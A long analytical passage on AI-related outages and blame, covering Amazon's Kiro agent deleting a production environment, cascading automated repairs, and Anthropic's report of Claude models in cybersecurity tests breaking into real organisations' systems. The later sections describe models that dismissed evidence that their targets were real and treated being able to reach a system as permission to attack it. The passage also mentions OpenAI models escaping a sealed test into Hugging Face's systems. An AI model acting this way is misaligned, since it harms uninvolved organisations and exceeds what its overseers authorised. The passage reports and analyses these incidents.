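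However, Amazon's position is sound advice about what to fix first, because a role with narrower permissions protects a service against careless engineers and broken scripts as well as agents. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare company Veradigm, similarly told TechTarget that nobody should have so much access to production without peer review, "AI or not". Accepting this advice doesn't rule out the agent's choice as one of the causes.

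After the outage, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access. The Decoder's reporter thought this was hard to reconcile with the claim of user error. But a reviewer can catch mistakes made by either a person or an agent, so the rule is compatible with both accounts. It also isn't an admission that AI was at fault, because companies often add safeguards against risks that played only a small part in an incident.

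The rule does show that peer review had not been mandatory for everyone with this kind of access, and that Amazon was able to require it. The missing safeguard was therefore under the company's control and not the engineer's. Whether it would have prevented the outage depends on what the reviewers review, which Amazon's wording leaves open. If they approve the granting of access, they might have noticed the role that was too wide. If they approve each change, they might have stopped the deletion, provided that they saw it coming and understood that customers would lose the service. The person who launched the agent can't be relied on for this. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96% did not trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. (SonarSource, which ran the survey, sells a tool for checking code.)

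### The outdated wiki page

In the second case, an AI tool only gave advice. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents within a week in early March 2026. One kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. Amazon reviewed the outages at a meeting on 10 March. According to the Financial Times, a document prepared for the meeting originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting.

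Amazon responded that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The company said that the cause of that incident was "unrelated to AI" and that none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

Amazon hasn't said that the wiki incident was the six-hour outage, though Roytburg's headline could suggest it by attributing the website's crash to the wiki advice. At the time, the company attributed the outage to "a software code deployment", according to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*. The engineer may have followed the wiki advice while deploying the code, or the two incidents may be unrelated. Nobody has published how long the wiki incident lasted or what it broke.

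In its one sentence, Amazon traces the wrong information to an outdated wiki page. The page was presumably accurate when it was written, but it wasn't updated when the system it described changed. This kind of failure is common, and harmless as long as nobody relies on the page.

The AI tool then read the page and produced advice. The word "inferred" suggests that the page did not state the advice explicitly, so the tool may have reasoned correctly from an obsolete fact, or it may have misread the page. If it reasoned correctly, its mistake was to treat an old description as evidence of how the system worked now. That is the same kind of error as trusting the name of a storage volume that engineers have since put to another use.

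Someone who opens an old wiki page can often tell that it is old, because it carries a date or mentions a system that no longer exists or a colleague who left years ago. A fluent answer from an AI tool may leave out all of these signs. It isn't known whether the tool that advised the engineer linked to the page or showed its date. This matters because a visible date would have let the engineer check the page's age with almost no effort. Without one, the engineer could still have looked up the page or asked the team that ran the system.

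Finally, the engineer acted on the advice and the mistake spread. Amazon says that its systems "allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact" than it should have had. The engineer probably didn't know that the page was out of date or that an error at this point could affect so much. Someone unaware of how far an error could spread would have seen less reason to check whether the page was current. Amazon maintained the wiki and designed the systems, so both were under its control.

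Amazon seems to have called the cause unrelated to AI because it used the word "cause" only for the user's error and for whatever let that error spread. There is a case for this usage, since people make mistakes from many sources of bad information, and a system that contains those mistakes is useful whatever the source. Amazon was also responding to reports that AI-written code had brought down the site. It says these reports were false and that the Financial Times partly corrected them.

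But an outage can involve no AI-written code and still be related to AI. By Amazon's own account, the engineer followed advice from an AI tool, and would presumably have done something else without it. Amazon's best reply would be that the engineer would otherwise have read the same page and made the same mistake. That is possible if the page itself contained the error, but much less likely if the tool introduced part of it. Either way, the engineer got the information through the tool, and a company that considers the tool unrelated to the outage has little reason to make it display the age of its sources. Amazon says it addressed the issue and updated its internal guidance, but gives no details.

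The deleted reference is weaker evidence than it looks, because it concerned a trend, not the wiki incident in particular, and somebody may have deleted it either because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing. It does show that somebody preparing the meeting thought AI-assisted changes had contributed to a series of incidents. According to Tom's Hardware, the factors listed in the notes also included the use of generative AI tools whose "best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". Roytburg reports that Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, also told staff that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop. The Financial Times reported that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, which Amazon denies.

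### The moral crumple zone

Amazon attributed both outages to user error. This resembles what Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, described in a 2019 article as a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for a larger system's failure, even if the operator had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology's reputation.

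One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, quotes her explanation of why the pilots took the blame. The main causes lay in the interaction between the crew and the automation, but regulators certify the autopilot, not that interaction, and the autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way its certification recognised. That left the pilots as the only component that could have failed. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes a similar arrangement in hospitals, where a chatbot recommends a dangerous combination of medicines and the nurse who was supposed to check it gets the blame for not noticing.

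Amazon reasons about Kiro in the same way. It infers that nothing malfunctioned because the agent used permissions it had, and that a person must therefore have erred. GeekWire notes that Amazon sells its agentic tools to AWS customers, which gives the company a reason to prefer this conclusion.

Elish's term doesn't fit perfectly, though, because it describes blame out of proportion to control, and outsiders don't know how much control the engineer had. If the engineer read a proposal to delete a live environment and approved it, "user error" is harsh but fair. Amazon also named no one, and in its statements it mentioned access controls and systems that let an error spread. Public blame seems to have fallen mainly on Amazon and its AI tools. The crumple zone is clearest in the wiki case, where the engineer's mistake was to believe what the company's tool had inferred from an internal wiki.

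### Experiments on who gets the blame

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments that tested whether people in general shift blame towards the human. Participants read about a two-member bank team whose loan decisions had turned out to be discriminatory or otherwise wrong. For some participants the team was two employees, and for others it was an employee and an AI system. The story didn't indicate which member had made the mistake. Participants then divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher numbers put more of it on one particular employee.

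In the second study, 602 people judged a team as outside observers. When the error was serious, they rated the employee's responsibility at about 65 points if the partner was an AI system and 51 if it was another employee, a gap of roughly 0.7 standard deviations (d = 0.71). For a filing error the effect was 0.60, so the gap depended little on how serious the harm was. In the first study, 302 people imagined being the employee and rated their own responsibility at 48 with an AI partner and 41 with a human one (d = 0.24). In the two remaining studies, with 296 and 601 participants, the effects were between 0.40 and 0.52.

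These results support part of Elish's idea. People hold someone, even themselves, more responsible when that person's partner is a machine than when the partner is human. In the first study, though, participants with an AI partner still rated their own responsibility slightly below the middle of the scale. Nyilasy and colleagues explain the effect by *perceived autonomy*, the degree to which people think a team member acts independently. In the second study, autonomy ratings statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. However, participants gave these ratings after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have adjusted them to match. The researchers also did not preregister the studies, which would have committed them to their analysis in advance.

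*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports that people blamed an AI system more than its user in a story where the user told it to make money and it did so by hacking bank accounts. Fifty participants rated the blame of each on a separate scale from 0 to 100. The AI system averaged 78 and the user 45 (d = 0.66). This effect size was calculated from each participant's two ratings, so it is not directly comparable with the figures from the bank studies.

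Carro and Lagnado then varied which decisions the user and the AI system had made, with just over 50 participants reading each version. When the user had asked for the hacking, participants gave the user 87 points of blame and the AI system 47 (d = 0.96). When the AI system had chosen the method, it got 74 and the user 50. Letting the system choose the goal as well barely changed the ratings (73 and 49). Blame therefore depended on who had chosen the harmful method and did not rise steadily with the system's autonomy.

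Other versions reversed the roles. When an AI system told a human to hack the accounts and the human obeyed, participants gave the human 87 points and the system 57. When the system asked only for money and the human thought of hacking, the human got 94 and the system about 25. An AI system that chose hacking after a human asked only for money had received 74. Participants mostly blamed whoever chose the hacking when the instruction left the method open, and they blamed a human more than an AI system for that choice. When the instruction specified hacking, they blamed the human more, whether the human had given the order or obeyed it.

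The Kiro outage, as the Financial Times describes it, resembles the version in which a person sets the goal and the machine chooses the means, which suggests that people would blame the agent more than the engineer. The wiki outage is closer to the version in which a human carries out a machine's instructions and bears most of the blame. Both comparisons are loose. Hacking banks is an obvious crime, whereas the engineer in the wiki outage had no evident reason to think the advice was wrong. The study's participants also knew exactly what each party had done, while the public does not know this about the Amazon outages.

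Earlier research is just as mixed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, summarises two well-known experiments on cars driven by humans, machines or both. Awad and colleagues found that people blamed the machine less when both drivers had made a mistake, while Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation they tested. *The Double Standard of Ownership* similarly notes that people often blame artificial agents less than humans but blame self-driving cars more. People probably have no general tendency to blame machines more or less than humans. The result depends on whether one compares a machine with its human partner or with a human in the same job, and on who seems to have made the choice.

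Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, suggest that such judgments can be useful even if they are unfair. They hold that an AI system can't be morally responsible, but that people who blame one are often reacting to a real fault in how an organisation built or deployed it. If people complain that they don't understand what the system did, the organisation should look at its transparency. If they complain that they couldn't intervene, it should look at how much authority it has given the machine. On this view, critics who blamed Kiro may have picked the wrong culprit but still pointed to something worth investigating, which is that the agent had an operator's permissions and needed no second approval.

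This is a reasonable way to begin an investigation, but it treats blame as stronger evidence than it is. In their last experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI system as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user had still asked only for money, yet the user's blame fell from 50 to 28, apparently because there were now more parties to share it. Amazon's account of the December outage includes a user and a misconfigured role, while the Financial Times's includes engineers and an agent that decided to delete something. Readers of the two accounts could blame different parties even if they agreed on what happened.

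## Automated repairs that spread a fault

In the Kiro outage, the agent reportedly took down the service it was working on. An agent can also make a sensible repair to one service and cause an outage in others. Some companies use agents that monitor running systems and respond to faults by restarting programs, redirecting traffic or adding capacity. Such an agent may have information about only the service it is repairing, while the repair affects databases and network connections that other services need.

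### A restart at the wrong moment

Sayali Patil, an engineer who built automation systems at Cisco and Splunk, described this kind of failure in a guest post for VentureBeat in May 2026. An agent notices that one service in a larger application is responding slowly and restarts the machines that run it. Restarting often fixes a slow service, for instance when a program has gradually filled up its memory. But the agent doesn't know that three other services are handling peak traffic, that a database is rebuilding an index (the structure it uses to find records quickly), or that 87% of a shared connection pool is in use. Such a pool is a limited set of open connections, usually to a database, that programs borrow and return.

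In Patil's account, the restart sets off a *thundering herd*, which grows into a wider cascade. A thundering herd occurs when many programs waiting for the same thing all request it at once and overload it. Patil writes that she has watched this kind of failure happen, but she names no company or system, so outsiders can't check the story. She also leaves out most of the steps between the restart and the cascade.

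The average number of connections in use equals the number of queries per second times the seconds that each query holds a connection. In a hypothetical pool of 100 connections, if programs send 1,000 queries a second and each holds a connection for 0.087 seconds, they use 87 connections on average. The pool fills if either figure rises by 15%, or if both rise by a little over 7%.

While the service restarts, it can't respond to requests. The programs that call it time out and retry, so requests pile up and arrive together when it comes back. The restart has also cleared the service's cache of recent answers, so it must query the database more often. Suppose it used to send 200 of the 1,000 queries a second and now sends 400. At the old speed, the new total of 1,200 would need 104 connections, and the database is probably slower now because it is handling the extra queries while rebuilding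 the index. The three busy services now have to wait for connections. Their callers time out and retry, which adds still more queries, and services that had nothing to do with the original fault begin to fail.

Google has documented a thundering herd. In June 2025, a faulty policy change crashed a system called Service Control across Google Cloud. Google's engineers switched off the faulty code everywhere within 40 minutes, according to the company's report, which its customer Ventrata reproduced. This repair was correct, but in some of the larger regions, Service Control overloaded the infrastructure it depended on as it restarted. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that Google admitted Service Control lacked "randomized exponential backoff", which makes each program wait for a random time before trying again, and longer after every failure, so that they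 don't all return together. Without it, the overload took another two hours and 40 minutes to resolve.

Whether the agent's restart was reasonable depends on what it could have looked up. Patil says that human engineers check dashboards and the stability of other services before they deliberately stress a system. If the agent could have queried the pool, skipping that check was a bad choice, because the query would have taken almost no effort. If nobody had given it access to those measurements, the fault lies more with whoever let it restart services without them. Patil doesn't say what caused the latency. It may have been the slow database, in which case restarting the service would not have fixed it.

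### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes a cascade in far more detail. The programs that started it were conventional rule-based software, not AI models.

The outage began in AWS's Northern Virginia region, in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services rely on. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), a directory that translates names into network addresses. A program called the DNS Planner regularly drew up new plans for DynamoDB's DNS records. Each plan listed the load balancers, which distribute incoming traffic, and the share each should receive. AWS ran three independent copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, to apply the plans, so that updates would continue if one copy failed.

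Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that it was newer than the plan applied before it. The Enactor then worked through the list of names, which normally took little time. On the night of 19 October, it went wrong as follows:

1. One Enactor fell far behind because it had to keep retrying its updates for several names.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every name.
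3. The second Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
4. At the same time, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main name in the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its freshness check had come so long before that the result was no longer true.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the live one.

DynamoDB's name now had no addresses. The deletion also left the records in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair them by hand. The failure began at 11:48 pm. AWS's engineers traced it to DNS 50 minutes later and had restored all the records by 2:25 am.

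Programmers call this a *race condition*, because the result depends on the order in which programs finish. Even if the slow Enactor had compared the plans again just before each update, another Enactor might still have applied a newer plan between the comparison and the update. The safe method is to combine the comparison and the update into a single operation that no other program can interrupt. The clean-up used a plan's age to judge whether it was in use, although the records would have shown this. If it had kept the old plan, DynamoDB would have had outdated addresses until the next update, but many of them might still have worked. Amazon had designed all of these programs, so it controlled what information they received as well as the rules for acting on it.

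Customers couldn't start new virtual servers in EC2, AWS's server rental service, though existing ones kept running. The program that manages EC2's physical machines has to renew a lease on each of them every few minutes, and the renewal depends on DynamoDB. By the time DynamoDB returned, many leases had expired. The program tried to renew them across the whole region, but there were so many that its attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 am, after trying several other remedies, engineers limited the incoming work and restarted selected machines that ran the program, which cleared the queues. Unlike the restart in Patil's story, which spreads the fault, these restarts helped end one after people had reduced the load.

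Other automatic responses then made things worse. The delays had left a backlog of network settings, so some new servers started before their settings arrived. The load balancers' health checks failed on these servers, which took working capacity out of service until the next check succeeded. Repeatedly removing and restoring capacity overloaded the health-check system, which triggered an automatic failover that removed even more. Engineers stopped this by turning off the failover at 9:36 am. In Redshift, a service for analysing large datasets, automation tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired. The replacements couldn't start, which left some customers' databases unavailable until the early hours of 21 October.

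The health checks and the Redshift replacements are closer to Patil's agent than the Enactors are, because they were meant to repair a fault, while the Enactors made routine updates. The outage shows that a large system can collapse without AI even when each part follows its rules, but it is not evidence that AI agents cause such collapses. Because the Enactors followed fixed rules, engineers could in principle have found the fatal sequence by testing and removed it permanently. An agent is harder to test because it has more actions to choose from and may respond differently to the same situation, but it might also notice something odd that no rule covers.

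### Controllers with the wrong model

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, proposed a general theory of such accidents in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). The theory treats safety as a problem of control. A controller is a person or machine that watches a process and acts to keep it within limits, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. The controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to find out its state, and a model of its current state and how that state can change. Leveson argues that accidents, especially those in which no component breaks, most often happen because the controller's model doesn't match the process. The controller then gives a command that would have been right if its model were accurate.

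*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) includes a detailed analysis of the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. An automatic protection system closed the route to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out of it. This also trapped gas in the reactor, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded. The protection system had worked as designed. The plant's designers and operators believed that the catalyst could not react with the chemical they used to warm the reactor. Scientists had once established this, but the catalyst's composition later changed and nobody repeated the test. Like the slow Enactor, the plant relied on a check that had gone out of date, though here the mistake developed over years.

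The same analysis fits both software cases, although the agent's model has to be inferred from what Patil says it did and didn't know.

| Controller | What its model implied | Actual state | Source of the mismatch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patil's agent | The restart would affect little beyond the slow service | Other services shared a pool that was nearly full | Missing feedback |
| Slow Enactor | Its plan was newer than the one in use | Another Enactor had applied a newer plan | Time lag |
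| Clean-up | Much older plans were no longer in use | An old plan was live | Wrong assumption in the design |
| Health checks | Servers that failed a check were faulty | Healthy servers lacked their network settings | Misleading feedback |

These failures need different remedies. More data would help the agent only if its model also covered how a restart affects the pool. The slow Enactor had the right data at the start but needed to get it again later. More frequent health checks would have produced the same wrong result and may have added to the load.

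Leveson also warns about processes that two controllers share. She cites Jacques Leplat's study of the steel industry, in which 67% of technical incidents with material damage occurred in areas of shared activity, although these areas made up only a small part of the work. The Enactors shared the DNS records, and a company that runs several repair agents would create many more shared areas.

A weakness of the theory is that investigators can describe almost any accident afterwards as a mismatch between a model and reality. The theory is most informative when they can establish the controller's model independently of the outcome. They can read an Enactor's model from the code and the stored plans, but for an agent built on a language model they can only infer it. Leveson says that her method doesn't assign blame to a person or group. It can show that the agent lacked a measurement of the pool,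 but deciding who should have provided one requires a separate argument.

### A shared budget for stress

Patil proposes treating the amount of stress a system can absorb as a budget that all teams and agents share. Every repair uses some of this budget, and so does every experiment in *chaos engineering*, the practice of deliberately causing faults to test how a system copes. If the remaining budget is below a set minimum, an agent must wait or hand the decision to a person.

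The system would continuously recalculate the stress budget from four kinds of signal. The main one is the *burn rate*, which is how fast the service is using up its allowance for errors. If the target is for 99.9% of requests to succeed each month, the allowance is the remaining 0.1%. At five times the expected rate, a month's allowance lasts six days, and Patil would treat the stress budget as almost empty. The other signals are the latency trend among the slowest 1% of requests, how full shared resources such as connection pools are, and changes in users' behaviour, such as more abandoned sessions. Patil developed the idea through research with engineers at companies including Intuit and GPTZero. She reports no trial of it and gives no formula for combining the signals.

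The budget would probably have stopped the restart in her scenario, because it measures conditions like a pool at 87%. It probably wouldn't have stopped the slow Enactor. AWS reports no errors for DynamoDB's customers before 11:48 pm, so the signals may all have looked normal. Changing a few addresses also puts almost no stress on a system. The addresses the Enactor wrote caused the damage, and no measure of spare capacity covers those.

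Even where stress is the problem, the signals arrive late. Suppose a service is allowed to fail 0.1% of requests and calculates its burn rate over the past hour. Traffic is steady, and after an hour without errors, 2% of requests begin to fail. Three minutes later, the hourly average is 3/60 × 2%, or 0.1%, so the burn rate looks normal even though errors are occurring at 20 times the permitted rate. A shorter period would catch this sooner, but it would also let brief, harmless disturbances stop useful repairs.

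A shared budget can also have a race condition. If the budget is 10 and two agents each plan a repair that uses 7, both may read 10, conclude that there is enough and start. The shared ledger Patil wants could prevent this if agents read the balance and reserved part of it in a single operation. But a reservation doesn't stop traffic from rising during the repair.

Someone also has to estimate how many resources a repair will use. A restart that is harmless on a quiet night may do serious damage at peak traffic, and predicting which will happen requires an accurate map of how services depend on each other. Patil warns that these maps go out of date, and that a language model working from an old one will give confident but wrong estimates of how far an experiment's effects will spread. The same applies to an agent estimating the effects of its own repair.

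Waiting has a drawback too. The latency that prompts a repair also lowers the budget, so the rule may block a restart just when the service needs one. Patil suggests involving a person, who may know about things the monitoring doesn't show, such as a recent software release or a promise to a customer. This is sensible but slow. After DynamoDB recovered, AWS's engineers took almost two hours to find the combination of limits and restarts that worked.

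Leveson states the basic limit as a principle of systems theory, that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". In a NeuBird AI (2026) survey of 1,039 operations professionals, 78% of organisations had experienced at least one incident in which no alert fired, which suggests that this channel often has gaps. However, NeuBird benefits from such findings because it sells AI tools for operations teams, and an incident without an alert may still have been visible in the underlying data. A budget would still be better than letting an agent restart services without checking anything else, as long as nobody treats ample remaining budget as proof that a repair is safe.

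Amazon's remedies are narrower. It is limiting how much capacity a single load balancer can remove during a failover, and it will slow incoming work in part of EC2 based on queue length. Both limits need only local measurements, and they would contain a wrong repair without anyone having to predict its effects on the whole system.

Another approach is to test the repair in a simulated copy of the system first. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) presents GuardedAct, a framework that treats an AI system's proposed repair as untrusted code. Before allowing the repair on the real system, GuardedAct runs it in the copy, predicts how far its effects will spread, and assesses how confidently one could undo it. A copy could have revealed the danger in Patil's scenario only if it reproduced the peak traffic, the index rebuild and the nearly full pool. Such conditions are difficult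 to reproduce accurately and may change before the real repair begins.

These safeguards mostly concern repairs that work locally but do damage elsewhere. Many proposed repairs may not work even locally. *E2E-REME* (2026) introduces MicroRemed, a benchmark that breaks an application, runs a repair written by a language model and checks whether the application has recovered. The benchmark was very difficult for existing models.

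### Missing from the outage record

After an outage, engineers usually write a *postmortem*, a review of what happened and what to change. Patil says that after a cascade like hers, engineers will probably record a service restart, a full connection pool or a period of high latency, and not mention the agent. She writes that most organisations have no category for an outage that began with an agent's action.

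The blog post *The Postmortem Template With No Row for the Model's Inference* (tianpan.co, 2026) explains how a postmortem template can cause this omission. If the template has no place to record an agent's wrong conclusion, the engineer writes that the instructions were ambiguous or that a guardrail was missing. Both may be true. The company then rewrites the instructions or adds the guardrail, but the agent may make the same kind of error elsewhere.

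People also tend to label an incident by whatever broke most visibly. *It wasn't DNS after all*, a newsletter article by theburningmonk about the AWS outage, points out that the DNS failure was only the first symptom of the race condition between the Enactors. One could go further back and ask why an Enactor was so slow, or why nobody had tested for such a delay. Leveson argues that a "root cause" depends on where the investigators decide to stop. When they want someone or something to blame, they often stop at the first suitable candidate.

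An infrastructure label can be accurate. In Patil's scenario, the nearly full pool was also a cause, and adding backoff would make any restart safer. But if the record omits who or what ordered the restart, and on what information, nobody can later count these cases or compare agents with human engineers.

Many smaller incidents are never made public. AWS commits to publishing summaries only of events with broad and significant effects on customers. Nobody appears to have published a count of outages that AI agents started. Patil cites a 21% rise from 2024 to 2025 in AI incidents reported to a public database, but that figure isn't limited to outages and may partly reflect more reporting.

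The nearest available data concern software automation in general. In *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, Nash (2024) searched more than 10,000 public incident reports for terms such as "automated" and "load balancer". The search produced 459 candidates, of which 189 remained in the final analysis. People had to intervene to resolve 75% of these incidents. Automation contributed to some of them, but in others it detected the problem or helped to solve it, so 189 is not a count of outages that automation caused. The 75% probably overstates how often people have to intervene, because problems that automation fixes quietly seldom lead to a public report.

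## Claude models told that real systems were simulated

The agents in the earlier cases lacked information or relied on outdated information, but in a series of cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude models false information. The prompts said the models were in a simulation without internet access, when they could reach the internet. In a few runs, the models broke into the systems of real organisations, which they mostly took to be part of the exercise.

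### The open connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes the first three incidents. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a piece of secret text, the "flag", on another machine in a fictional network. Developers use these exercises to measure how much a model could help attackers, so Anthropic ran the models without the filters that stop its released products from doing this kind of work. The models still had their ordinary safety training.

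Another company, Irregular, had built the test environments. The environments had a live internet connection because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company noticed it.

Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and entered the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. The Claude models, by contrast, had used a connection that someone had left open. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model might have reached the internet. It found six that had affected a total of three organisations, and four of the six had attacked the same one. By 30 July it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

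The count later rose to seven runs and four organisations. In an alignment assessment published on 9 September, Anthropic added an incident from January involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first review had missed it because its search left out a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe as these.

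Anthropic and Irregular could both have easily discovered the mistake by trying to open a public website from inside the environment. The models could discover it only from evidence they came across, and being told that the systems were simulated gave them a reason to distrust that evidence. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

### How a false premise absorbs evidence

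Bayes' rule shows how much a false instruction can excuse. In its simplest form, it multiplies the old odds by a *likelihood ratio* to get the new odds. For these tests, the odds are those that the system is real, and the ratio is how many times more probable a clue is on the real internet than in a simulation.

Suppose the people testing a model have told it that its internet is simulated, so it starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 that the internet is real. It then finds independent clues, each three times as likely on the real internet as on a simulated one. The table shows the model's resulting probability that the internet is real, depending on how it interprets the clues. All the numbers are invented.

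| Clues so far | Reads each correctly (ratio 3) | Thinks a simulation would look almost the same (ratio 1.2) | Takes each as a sign of simulation (ratio 1/3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.17% | 0.004% |
| 7 | 69% | 0.36% | below 0.0001% |
| 10 | 98% | 0.62% | below 0.0001% |

After three clues, a model that began undecided would be 96% confident that the internet is real. The misinformed model is only 2.6% confident, despite reasoning correctly, and needs seven clues in total before it should think the internet is probably real. A false instruction therefore delays the right conclusion but doesn't prevent it, as long as the model reads the evidence correctly.

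The middle reading is partly defensible. Test designers try to make their environments look realistic, and Anthropic points out that a realistic target is not clear evidence of a real one. But a model that applies this reasoning to every clue can see ten of them and hardly change its estimate. On the last reading, clues that the internet is real make the model more certain that it isn't, because the model takes them as signs of an elaborate simulation. The instruction should affect only the starting odds, because a model that also uses it to interpret each clue counts it again every time.

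### Mythos 5

Claude Mythos 5 came closest to the last column. According to Anthropic, it reasoned early in its run that if the internet were real, its plan would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because it did not recognise the genuine authorities that vouched for the websites' identity, and partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. A model's training data end before its release, so the correct date can look wrong to it. When outside systems reacted to its actions, it took them for scripted parts of the exercise. Its actions affected 15 real systems, and through one of them it reached a security company's data.

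For the September assessment, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result that the model had received during the incident, without the preceding text. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system, whereas the model in the original run had clearly drawn that conclusion after about 1% of its actions. The difference overstates the model's bias, because the copies had not read the false instruction and Anthropic asked them directly whether the evidence pointed to a real system. The model in the original run did not consider that question 27% of the time.

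In a second experiment, Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after settling on its plan, the model said in up to 88% of its answers that they might. By the time it carried out the plan, it almost never said so, even though it had since seen more evidence that the internet was real. The instruction hadn't changed, so something else must have made the answers less accurate. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model interprets new evidence in favour of whatever it is already doing.

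The false belief doesn't fully explain the choice either. Just before the model committed to its plan, Anthropic edited the latest results to make it more obvious that the internet was real. The model then said that the internet was or might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11% without the edit. But it took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns with or without the edit. Only an outright statement that the machine in question was live on the public internet always made it abandon its original route, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

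In one replay, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 for the probability that the target was real, and it answered 5%. With the payoffs from the earlier deletion example (+10 or −10,000), going ahead at 5% has an expected value of about −490. Anthropic pointed out that the model had said it wouldn't take this step against a real target, and asked why it was proceeding. The model replied that the probability was actually 1 to 2% or less. Even at 1%, the expected value is about −90. Mythos 5 therefore seems to have wrongly believed the target was simulated and made a choice that was bad even given that belief.

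### The research model

An unreleased research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, had better grounds for believing it was in a simulation. Partway through the test, the environment automatically shut down the model's target. While looking for it, the model reached the internet and spent a long time testing whether what it saw was real. Some results were misleading. A well-known public data store was missing, and some replies arrived implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet, took neighbouring machines for other contestants' targets, and broke into one of them. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

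In July, Anthropic presented this ending as a reason for cautious optimism about newer models, but its September experiments made the ending look more like luck. When Anthropic reran the model from the point of recognition, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, half of the runs would still be going after about 120 actions. The evidence did matter, because no rerun stopped when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictional one. All of them stopped when Anthropic wrote into the model's reasoning that the situation was real, a conclusion the model rarely drew by itself.

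Its reading of the evidence was also biased, though less than Mythos 5's. Separate copies judged 66% of the test results to be signs of the real internet, compared with 31% in the original run. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model decided 75% of the time that it was in a simulation, so the mistake wasn't a fluke, even though the model had tried to check.

In another experiment, Anthropic added an instruction that let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then gave up every time, within four turns of finding its target gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abort the task eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the test running. Some of the models' persistence therefore came from tests that they could neither complete nor leave. That does not justify attacking strangers,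 but a working exit would probably have prevented both incidents.

### Opus 4.7

Claude Opus 4.7 had spent most of its time attacking the fictional company without success when it found a real company with almost the same name. Anthropic reports that in all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real. In two runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise, and it did not stop in any of the four.

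The false instruction that the test had no internet access helps explain the model's behaviour. If the instruction were true, the organisers must have provided everything the model could reach, which could include a real company that had agreed to take part. When Anthropic questioned the model about the attack, it said in 89% of answers that the company was real and in 75% that it had authorisation. But the model had also seen a public website with hundreds of real users, which was evidence against the instruction, and it kept relying on the instruction anyway.

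Opus 4.7's behavior depended more on whether it believed it had permission than on whether it believed the systems were real. In unedited reruns, it acted against the company's site about 69% of the time. When a public record showing a business several years old was added, the rate was about 67%. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted lowered the rate to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was only reading. A message from the test's operator prohibiting access stopped the behavior completely.

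Opus 4.7 could have dealt with the question of permission by reasoning alone. When Anthropic asked who had authorised an attack on a real company, the model answered every time that nobody had. Unprompted, it raised the question in 1.5% of reruns. In Foster's terms, it treated capability as evidence of authority when it argued that the company was in scope because the model could reach it.

### From operational failure to failed judgement

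In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs the test.) The models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations, and none had pursued a goal of its own. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It linked this approach to blameless postmortems, in which a team looks for problems to fix rather than people to punish, so the phrase does not amount to an admission that Anthropic alone was at fault.

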